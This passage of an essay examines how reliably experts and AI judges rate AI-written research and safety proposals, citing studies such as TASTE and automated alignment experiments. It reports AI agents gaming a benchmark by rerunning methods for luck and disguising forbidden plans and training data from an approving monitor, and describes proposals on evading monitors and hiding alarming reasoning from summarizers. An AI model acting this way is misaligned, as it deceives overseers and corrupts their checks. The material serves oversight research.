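Few of the ideas were impossible to carry out. The researchers made about three changes to each idea, some of which fixed steps that couldn't be done as written. One AI idea relied on ethical dilemmas from a dataset that doesn't exist. Another called for a technique that requires access to a model's inner workings, which the companies selling the models don't provide. Other steps cost too much. In six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ideas, the researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic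 scoring to save time and money.

One of these six, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, shows how an expensive step can make a plan more attractive. The plan was to recruit cultural experts and native speakers of various languages to rate a model's answers, and this was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human evaluation. But such cases explain only a small part of the gap. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

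Only one project stopped because of the idea itself. The researcher found the idea so vague that they had to invent much of the method, so Si and colleagues dropped it from the study. The study therefore shows that experts overrated how well workable plans would do, as with the night-baking plan. It does not show that they approved plans nobody could carry out, and it could not have found many such plans, because the ideas had to be feasible within three months and the researchers could fix minor problems. All the ideas concerned prompting, and only six of the 43 concerned AI safety, too few to compare with the rest.

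### Could the gap be regression to the mean?

Regression to the mean could have produced some of the gap. As with the optimizer's curse, an unusually high score is partly luck, so the idea's next score tends to be lower. The AI ideas that people carried out happened to score higher than average for expected effectiveness, with a mean of 6.00 compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The human ideas that people carried out had averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 average for all human ideas.

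Suppose the differences between ideas within each set were entirely luck. New ratings would then bring each group back to the average of its full set. For effectiveness, the AI ideas would fall by up to 0.52 points and the human ideas would rise by 0.27, so regression could explain at most 0.79 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further. The same calculation for the other scores, always using the set of AI ideas that favours the objection, gives:

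| Score | How much further AI ideas fell | Most that regression could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.65 |

At least half of each difference remains. But a sceptic could go further and suppose that the AI and human ideas were equally good, so that even the higher average of the full AI sets was luck. The AI ideas that people carried out started 1.17 points ahead on effectiveness and ended 0.66 points behind, which together make up the 1.83-point difference. If the initial lead was luck, regression would remove it, leaving only the final 0.66-point deficit, which chance could also explain.

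This version of the objection weakens the claim that experts overrate AI ideas more than human ones, and that claim is less certain than the published significance tests suggest. But the objection doesn't explain the AI ideas' final score of only 4.13. When reviewers judged the written proposals, they gave every full set of ideas an average above 5 for expected effectiveness, so regression to the mean alone should have left the AI ideas above 5. Stricter marking of finished papers might account for about 0.3 points of the drop, judging by how far the human ideas ended up below the average of their full set. The rest is hard to explain unless reviewers expected too much of the AI ideas.

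The way the ideas were chosen is another possible cause. Each human writer submitted one idea, while a ranking system picked each AI idea from many on the same topic. If the system's rankings matched the reviewers' tastes, it would have picked ideas that they were likely to overrate. However, its rankings agreed with these reviewers only 53% of the time about which ideas were among the best and worst, so its picks probably didn't suit them especially well. Si's own picks scored higher overall than the system's, which suggests that one expert's picks appeal to other experts, but not that those ideas work better.

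### Do better ratings mean better results?

Overrating ideas does less harm if better ideas still get higher scores, so Si and colleagues also compared each idea's score before the experiments with its score afterwards. If reviewers had foreseen the results, the correlations between these scores would be well above zero.

| Correlation between scores before and after | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
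| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These correlations are close to zero. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to be less exciting afterwards (a correlation of −0.32), but with so few ideas, this could be chance.

Noise in the ratings would also have hidden much of any real foresight. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the scores that two human reviewers gave the same ICLR 2026 paper had a correlation of only 0.18. If individual reviewers' scores have a correlation of $r$, then the reliability of an average of $k$ scores (the share of its variation that reflects what reviewers agree on) is

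$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The Stanford ideas had about 2.3 reviews each before the experiments and 4.2 afterwards, which with $r = 0.18$ gives reliabilities of 0.34 and 0.48. Even if what the reviewers agreed on before the experiments predicted perfectly what they agreed on afterwards, the correlation between the average scores would be only

$$\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.48} \approx 0.40$$

The reviewers were probably weak at predicting results, since all eight correlations are well below 0.40. The 0.17 for the AI ideas' effectiveness would not be enough to show this on its own, because in a sample of 24 ideas a true correlation of 0.40 could easily show up as anything from 0 to 0.7.

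A more direct test is to ask experts which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers that had tested both on the same tasks. They removed the results and recruited 25 NLP researchers to predict the winners. Each of the 45 pairs had five judges, most of whom had published on the topic, and each judge spent about nine minutes on it. The majority picked the winner in 22 pairs, or 49%.

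Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raises accuracy to 60%, but that figure is inflated because those researchers were chosen using the answers. Under the bell-curve model used for Planorama, even 60% would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.31 between judged and true value. The researchers didn't agree much either. On average, each sided with the majority 75% of the time, whereas five people tossing coins would each do so 69% of the time.

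The researchers also often picked the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one. The neuroscience experts in Weisberg and colleagues' study were not swayed by irrelevant technical detail. But complicated mathematics might be a real advantage in a new method, so even an expert may find it hard to ignore.

The results were partly predictable. Wen, Si and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 pairs, including 29 of the 45 that human researchers had judged. They also had it predict whether ideas from the Stanford execution study would beat an existing method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases, which is encouraging, but chance could produce a result that good. Published methods have already survived some selection, so choosing between two of them may be harder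 than telling a good proposal from a hopeless one.

### How experts rate feasibility

Other researchers have since asked experts to rate AI research plans, but have not carried out the plans. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, January 2026) reports 30 ratings that six experts gave to proposals from five AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 5, the ratings averaged 3.57 for novelty and 2.80 for feasibility, meaning how realistic the plan was for a PhD-level researcher with a month or two. The experts therefore noticed practical problems when asked about them.

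Ratings of novelty and feasibility had a weak positive correlation (0.23), which Saraogi and colleagues take as a sign that a plan can be original without being impractical. But a generous rater gives high scores for both, which would create a positive correlation even if novel plans were somewhat less feasible. The study is also very small, and its description is inconsistent, with thirty proposals in the abstract but five in the methods section.

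*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, July 2026) compared AI and human plans for eight real research projects. For each project, a researcher working on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did each of three AI models from 2025. Four senior researchers rated all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The AI plans averaged 3.51 and the human plans averaged 3.52.

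The AI plans scored lowest on feasibility, which included the timeline and awareness of risks, averaging 3.24. The human plans did little better at 3.31. The reviewers recognised 79% of the AI plans as AI-written, sometimes because of unrealistic timelines or irrelevant methods. They still gave both groups about the same average score, so either these faults lowered the AI plans' scores only slightly or the plans' strengths made up for them. The Stanford reviewers had also rated AI and human ideas about equally feasible before they knew how the ideas would turn out.

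### AI reviewers and AI-written plans

Liu and colleagues also gave the plans to two newer AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, with the same instructions.

| Reviewer | Average for AI plans | Average for human plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about a point higher than the researchers did, but scored the human plans about the same as the researchers. Neither favoured plans from its own company's model. Both also correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written each plan, but this probably didn't cause the preference, since the gap remained when a model rated all the plans before judging who had written them. Nobody carried out the plans, so the AI reviewers could in principle be right. Still, the gap was especially large for clarity and structure,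 where AI plans scored almost 5 out of 5, and smallest for whether the methods suited the goal.

A judge's biases matter for training methods like the one Goel and colleagues used, where a model judges the plans. If every plan comes from an AI, a preference for AI writing doesn't necessarily change the ranking. But a judge that gives nearly every plan full marks for clarity can't use clarity to tell them apart.

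AI judges can also mistake unusual ideas for promising ones. In *HindSight* (2026), AI systems proposed 200 ideas using only papers published before a cutoff date, and researchers checked whether later papers pursued similar ideas. The more novel a language model rated an idea, the less likely it was to match a later paper (correlation −0.29). Later papers are an imperfect measure, since researchers may not have tried a good idea yet.

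### Ideas from the models of 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. In *rTaste*, Art Kanke (2026) tested six models from that year, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five small experiments for each paper, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. The model also set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the chance of passing it and ranked the five experiments. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, with up to 45 minutes on a powerful graphics processor for each.

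Of Kanke's 415 experiments, 412 ran and produced a result. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a separate project with older models, reports that software could carry out over 90% of the ideas for one kind of model training. So current models can usually write a small computer experiment that runs. But three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty found only 194 of Kanke's 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new.

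The models were also only moderately good at choosing among their own ideas. A model's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The top choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new. Four models overestimated their experiments' chances of passing, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 underestimated theirs.

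Kanke had no human evaluators, and the auditors judged value after seeing the results, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have overrated these experiments before they were run. No one appears to have repeated the Stanford comparison, in which experts rated ideas before and after they were carried out, with models from 2026. One likely reason is the amount of work involved, since the 43 projects in the original took researchers about 4,400 hours.

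## What is at stake when AI proposes how to make AI safe?

When reviewers in the Stanford studies overrated a prompting idea, someone spent about a hundred hours on it, and then everyone could see how well it had worked. A mistake about how to make AI safe could do far more harm and take longer to notice. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere are already testing how much safety research AI systems can take over, and people will have to judge what those systems propose.

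In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The ratings show how much such reviewers agree and what sort of proposal they like, but not whether the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals.

### How ten researchers rated an AI's proposals

The process started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals and wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI judges cut the 80 to 20, and an AI agent picked three of those, partly for their resemblance to the human proposals. The model then wrote ten revised versions of each, and an AI judge kept the best. The researchers therefore saw only proposals that had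 passed several rounds of selection based on their text.

One of these proposals laid out experiments to test whether clues such as delays in a monitoring system's responses would help an AI trying to evade that system.

Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, with about six minutes per proposal, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, with whom the researcher had not spoken.

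| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion did not change that overall, and only the strongly confident judgements matched clearly more often than chance. The 68% is based on 58 preferences, so chance could explain the rise from 59%. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and agreed with the others 62% of the time, compared with 59% for all of their preferences before discussion.

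Discussion may still have an effect that averaging does not, because agreement stayed at 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the discussion partners' original scores. Requiring a larger difference between scores had a bigger effect. When a strongly confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart, the others agreed 83% of the time, though only 18 pairs met this condition.

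Recordings of the discussions help to explain the disagreements. An AI model summarised 129 of them and sorted them by main cause:

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments would find or how future AIs would behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and ease of completion | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
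| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about whether the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

Reviewers with more time, clearer text and a better knowledge of the literature could avoid about a third of these disagreements. The largest group is about how well a technique will carry over to new cases, and more reading would not settle these because the proposed research is supposed to find that out. In one discussion, one researcher defended a project as the simplest first step towards detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), while the other thought it unoriginal and preferred a different project. They understood each other's views, but neither changed their ranking.

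### A preference for novel and difficult projects

Baig and colleagues used the clearest judgements to build a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI models. It has 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher about 77% of the time.

They then asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable, meaning that a competent two-person team was more likely to finish it within the fellowship's limits. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal the models rated more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. They also tended to prefer the one rated less tractable, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.42 in the paper's chart, although its text gives roughly −0.2.

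A proposal that two people cannot finish in four months with the money available is infeasible in the sense that it needs too many resources. The correlations could therefore mean that safety researchers reward infeasible plans.

Reviewers may also have a good reason to prefer harder projects. Easy projects may be easy because they matter less, and other people may already have done the important ones. Suppose one project has a 30% chance of producing a result worth 100, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 20. The harder project has an expected value of 30 and the easier one 18, so a good reviewer should prefer the harder one. If the harder project's real chance were 10%, its expected value would be only 10, and preferring it would be a mistake.

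The instructions also encouraged this taste. The researchers were told that a proposal need not fit the time limit perfectly, because somebody would adjust its scope later, and that only a project needing a drastic change of direction should lose marks. They were also told to penalise proposals that added nothing to well-known published work. Someone who followed these instructions could produce both correlations while judging feasibility accurately. The instructions may also explain why these researchers liked novelty when the medical grant reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment had marked it down.

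The evidence on tractability is also weak because it comes from AI models rather than the researchers or completed projects. The five sets of ratings are not independent findings, since they all cover the same 92 pairs, drawn from only 50 proposals. But anyone who trained an AI on these preferences would reward proposals that look harder to finish, whether or not the researchers had good reasons for liking them. Feasibility had almost no correlation with the overall score in the Stanford study, but the correlation may be negative here.

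Using an AI judge instead would not fix this. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs of proposals. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. This was partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers had told them to ignore. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. But even a model that always agreed with the researchers would only reproduce their preferences, including any mistakes they share.

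### Two AI proposals in a real competition

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship. An earlier system had written 40 proposals on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might misbehave. One author read all 40 and showed three to the others, who chose the best two. The selectors didn't notice that an AI had written the two proposals.

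The proposal ranked last out of 74 was to catalogue ways to change the format of a model's written reasoning, such as making it split questions into parts, and test which of them made the reasoning reflect more accurately how the model reached its answer. Another, ranked 37th, was to investigate whether an AI could word its reasoning so that a second AI, summarizing it for a human overseer, would leave out anything alarming.

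Reviewers can evidently reject an AI's safety proposal, even one that three people working on the subject had picked as one of the best two of 40. But there were only two proposals and neither has produced results, so it is impossible to tell whether the selectors or the authors judged better. Baig and colleagues take the second proposal's middling rank as a sign partly that models can write good proposals and partly that people cannot judge one reliably in 30 minutes. They had also asked researchers to compare AI proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the tie is weak evidence about quality.

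### How approved research could add up to a wrong conclusion

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute explain why such errors could matter a great deal. They examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research.

In this plan, each generation of agents works with human researchers to study the next generation. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new AI is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is reassuring enough, the developers deploy the new AI, which then helps assess its successor.

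The paper by Bowkis and colleagues is about a case in which the agents are not scheming and their research looks convincing, but its conclusion is wrong. It sets aside the possibilities that the agents might sabotage the research or that nobody might find a way to align the next AI. If nobody found a way, the developers would at least know that they had failed.

Their argument starts from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Proving a theorem is not fuzzy, because experts can agree on whether a proof is correct. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can state exact criteria for what a bus looks like, but people are good at it and can easily supervise a machine that does it. Deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about much more capable models is both fuzzy and hard to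 supervise. So is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, which is close to what the raters in *TASTE* did.

Low agreement among reviewers shows that the task is fuzzy, but it doesn't show that their judgement is systematically flawed. People can also disagree because of random errors, which would average out with more reviewers. Showing a systematic flaw requires comparing reviewers' judgements with results. The Ideation-Execution Gap does this for ideas about prompting, but nobody has done the same for safety research.

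People approve research that looks correct to them, so training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an AI's work contains 100 errors that reviewers each have a 90% chance of catching, and 100 that they each have a 10% chance of catching. On average, they find 100 errors and miss 100. If training removes 90% of the first kind and none of the second, reviewers then find 19 errors and miss 91. The work looks about five times as reliable, but it contains nearly as many hidden errors as before. If training also rewards errors of the second kind, as it did when Wen and colleagues' models learned to write convincing wrong answers, the number of hidden errors rises.

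Some errors may also be unlike any that people make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name reveals the test if the model being tested can read it. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer may not look for it because a human researcher is unlikely to make it. Later, agents may rely on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow. They may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

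### Ten papers with the same flaw

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not scheming. Together the papers are very reassuring if they are independent, but they may all be wrong at once if they all depend on one doubtful assumption about how AI systems work.

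Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and that each reassuring paper is three times as likely to appear if the AI is not scheming. But there is a probability $c$ that a shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would look equally reassuring either way. After $n$ reassuring papers, the odds that the AI is scheming are

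$$\frac{P(\text{scheming})}{P(\text{not scheming})} = (1-c)\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n + c$$

| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 5% risk of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 4.8% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 4.8% |

Someone who treats ten papers as independent evidence underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly 3,000. Ninety more papers of the same kind would not lower the risk further, which requires work that tests the assumption or does not rely on it.

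Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because many agents may be copies of the same model or have learned from the same data and reward model. Reviewers would then have to judge how strongly the errors in different papers are linked, which is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

### Finding out too late

Science often recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and the mistake did no great harm in the meantime.

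Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this kind of safe correction. Researchers cannot test an advanced AI by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge what these reveal. If they are too optimistic, developers may discover the error only after deploying a dangerous AI.

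Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and some steps have more support than others. Wen and colleagues' results support the claim about approval, at least for small models and hurried evaluators. Unfamiliar mistakes could be harder or easier to catch, since an error that no person would make may stand out. The claim about late discovery depends on what the AI can do. Developers can correct many failures in deployed systems before the failures cause serious damage. Bowkis and colleagues agree that people can test alignment methods on current models, but doubt that the methods will still work on models more capable than people. Their argument therefore applies most clearly to the first AI that could do irreversible harm, and much less to the models that developers release every few months.

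Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. Developers could train them on similar tasks with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over. But someone would have to judge performance on the hard task to check whether it had, which is the original difficulty. Developers could also split the hard judgement into easier ones that people can make reliably, which is called scalable oversight. Some of the pieces will still call for judgement, and they argue that existing methods have no good way to combine the pieces when their errors are linked.

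### Is it easier to judge a proposal than to produce one?

People who hope to automate alignment research usually argue that reviewers don't need to be as clever as the AI, because judging work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, lists this among five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm Optimistic about Our Alignment Approach* (2022). He says the principle holds across many fields, including alignment. He wanted to build an AI that could make more progress on alignment than people can, and have people check its work, instead of trying to solve every alignment problem in advance.

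Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, supports Leike on this point. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he holds that in practically every area of research and development, verifying a contribution is much easier than coming up with it. In an online discussion of Leike's plan, one participant argued that if judging alignment proposals were no easier than producing them, it would also be hard to convince anyone that good proposals from people were worth adopting.

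A critic replied that the real danger was people being too easily persuaded by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The critic gave the example of AES, a widely used cipher. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher secure, and still nobody has proved that AES is secure. Christiano answered that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is still easier than inventing either.

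Both can be right, because judging a proposal can be easier than producing one and still not be reliable enough. In 2022, Leike distinguished between precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, and recall, the share of good proposals that the evaluator accepts. He argued that precision matters much more, because an evaluator who rejects many good proposals can have the AI write more.

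Let $g$ be the share of all proposals that are good, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of bad proposals that the evaluator accepts. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{g\,r}{g\,r + (1-g)\,f}$$

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 proposals are good, and the evaluator accepts half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The evaluator then accepts 5 good proposals and about 50 bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proposals are good. With 10,000 proposals in the same proportions, the evaluator accepts ten times as many of each, and the share is still 9%. For nine in ten accepted proposals to be good, the evaluator could accept only about one in 1,800 of the bad ones, which is a very demanding standard for people who have six minutes, or even a week, to review each proposal.

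Leike thought people were unlikely to meet such a standard unaided, though he was not certain they would fail when evaluating the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. If they succeeded, he wrote, ordinary RLHF might be enough to align such a system. He put more hope in a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them. In *Why I'm Optimistic about Our Alignment Approach*, he also left open how much easier judging is without feedback from the real world, and asked whether reviewing code is still easier than writing it if the reviewer cannot run it. Evaluators who approve a plan before anyone has tried it lack the same kind of feedback.

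Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had doubted in 2012 that people could usefully inspect a planning Oracle's reasoning, objects that a flawed judge does worse as the proposer becomes more capable. If the judge can be fooled, training teaches the AI to find whatever fools the judge, and a more capable AI finds more of it. He has asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI to report the good ones. In the formula, $f$ rises as the AI gets better at writing bad proposals that look good, so an evaluator who is precise enough for one AI may not be precise enough for a more capable one.

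In *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to their different views on how easy it is to verify solutions. Wentworth had earlier argued that an AI searching for documents that look like good alignment proposals will nearly always find a bad one. Of all possible ten-page documents that would look like good proposals to a human reader, only a tiny fraction would be good, because being good is an additional, complicated requirement.

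Christiano objected that this would apply equally to documents that people write, yet human research is not almost entirely persuasive nonsense. Wentworth replied that people can look at their own reasoning as they write, so they don't have to rely on the finished document alone, whereas an AI's account of its reasoning may be as misleading as its proposal. Another participant pointed out that the problem comes from rewarding human approval, so an AI that only imitates existing alignment research would produce persuasive bad proposals no more often than people do. This seems right, but selecting the best-looking of many imitations would bring the problem back.

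The two sides also had different kinds of review in mind. Christiano conceded that when people judge quickly, an AI can fool them more easily than it can do good work. He expected the opposite in long reviews in which well-informed critics search for flaws. The ratings in *TASTE* come from quick reviews, so they can't settle whether he is right about long ones.

Writing something oneself can also be easier than checking someone else's version. A programmer writing software can stick to methods they understand, but if they receive a large amount of code from a contractor, they have to understand whatever the contractor chose to do, and may find it harder to rule out security holes than to start again. An evaluator faces the same difficulty if an AI's plan uses methods the evaluator would have avoided.

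### Checking the checkable work first

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) takes a middle position. He focuses on AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, a goal he takes from Leike and calls an "alignment MVP". In a talk from the same year, *Video and Transcript of Talk on Automating Alignment*, he explains that he thinks this goal is urgent because making advanced AI safe may take a lot of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few.

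Carlsmith separates the problem of judging an AI's work from the further problem of dealing with an AI that actively works against people. On the first, he worries most about conceptual research, which uses neither experiments nor formal methods. One example is an argument about which goals a certain kind of training would give a future AI. People already know a lot about checking experiments and proofs, so AI could take over experimental and formal research first, and the results might then help people judge the conceptual arguments.

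Alignment research includes tasks of varying difficulty. Yudkowsky's objection has little force against a machine-checked proof, because persuasive writing cannot make a false proof pass. It has more force on the question of whether the theorem describes a real AI. Experiments raise the same question. Two reviewers can agree on what happened when researchers tested a small model but disagree about whether a larger one would behave the same way, as the reviewers in *TASTE* often did.

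### When a benchmark decides

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated a kind of alignment research whose results a computer can measure. They asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train unwanted behaviours out of smaller models. The ten behaviours included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. They chose these partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Public benchmarks exist for such failures, so nobody has to judge a proposed fix by reading it.

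Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, and each then proposed a training method as a short paper with no results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program tested the model and published its score, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts.

The score combined three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen, Wen and Kirchner calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

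$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing the behaviour in only one kind of test. They also hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents.

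For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly every case they reduced the behaviour in longer conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke it. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. They acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts at each behaviour. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. So the experiment shows that proposing, testing and trying again works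 well when a test takes half an hour, but not that the AI's first proposals were better than the human ones.

The scores also showed that complexity and novelty, which can impress reviewers on paper, were unreliable signs of a better method in these runs. More complex methods scored higher, but mainly because the agents' methods became both more complex and better during a run. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the connection weakened or reversed. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it did not consider novel enough. The resulting methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks, but in the auditor's conversations one did much better and the other did worse.

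### Cheating on the benchmark

Agents can also exploit a benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI monitors to search the record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent simply ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as a "lottery". This exploits the optimizer's curse deliberately. In 10, the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to hide this from the monitor. In 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals by disguising a forbidden plan as an acceptable one. (Some attempts involved more than one of these.)

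Only one cheating attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none of the winning methods involved cheating. The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitors caught, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The disguised plans are small, real examples of proposals written to win approval rather than to describe what the agent would do, although the approver was an AI model.

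The benchmarks could miss problems even without cheating. To ensure that the fixes didn't damage the models in other ways, the researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear loss in general knowledge, maths or following instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a loss had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the check was sure to catch it. All ten winning methods passed, although they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

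The benchmarks still relied on judgement, since people chose them and AI models graded some of the answers. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an AI-run audit of all ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Someone must still judge whether a model that does well in such an audit would also behave well when it has a real opportunity to do harm, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement among the hardest to supervise.

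## Which feasibility checks work before a plan is carried out?

The AI agents that trained unwanted behaviours out of small models could test a method in half an hour and then propose a better one. People who ask an AI for a plan usually have to decide whether to adopt it before seeing results, but they can still check more than how convincing it looks. A computer can test whether the steps fit together, and a cheap trial can test part of the plan. Records of earlier plans can show how often similar ones worked. Evaluators can also compare the text with a list of criteria. This works for almost any plan but relies on judgement more than the other checks do.

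### Testing the steps by computer

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan one step at a time. Someone first describes the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which change the situation for the next step.

Suppose the bakery wants to replace an old refrigerator. It is full and stands in the only suitable bay. A spare cold room is empty, and the new refrigerator has arrived. The AI proposes three steps:

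| Step | Preconditions | Situation at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stock to the cold room | Cold room is empty | Cold room is empty | Passes |
| Install the new refrigerator | New one is on site, bay is free | New one is on site, old one is still in the bay | Fails |
| Remove the old refrigerator | Old one is empty | | Not reached |

The validator rejects this plan and reports that the bay isn't free. If the AI swaps the last two steps, every precondition holds and the plan reaches its goal, so the validator accepts it. How persuasively the plan is written doesn't affect either result.

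Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) build on such programs in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In their design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it, including a validator where one exists. If a critic rejects the plan, the model receives a description of the error and tries again. They report that GPT-4 solved about a third of problems unaided on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, but 82% when a validator could send its plans back up to 15 times. When researchers disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, the validator still let no incorrect plan through, but the success rate with the validator was only about 10% because GPT-4 seldom produced a correct plan.

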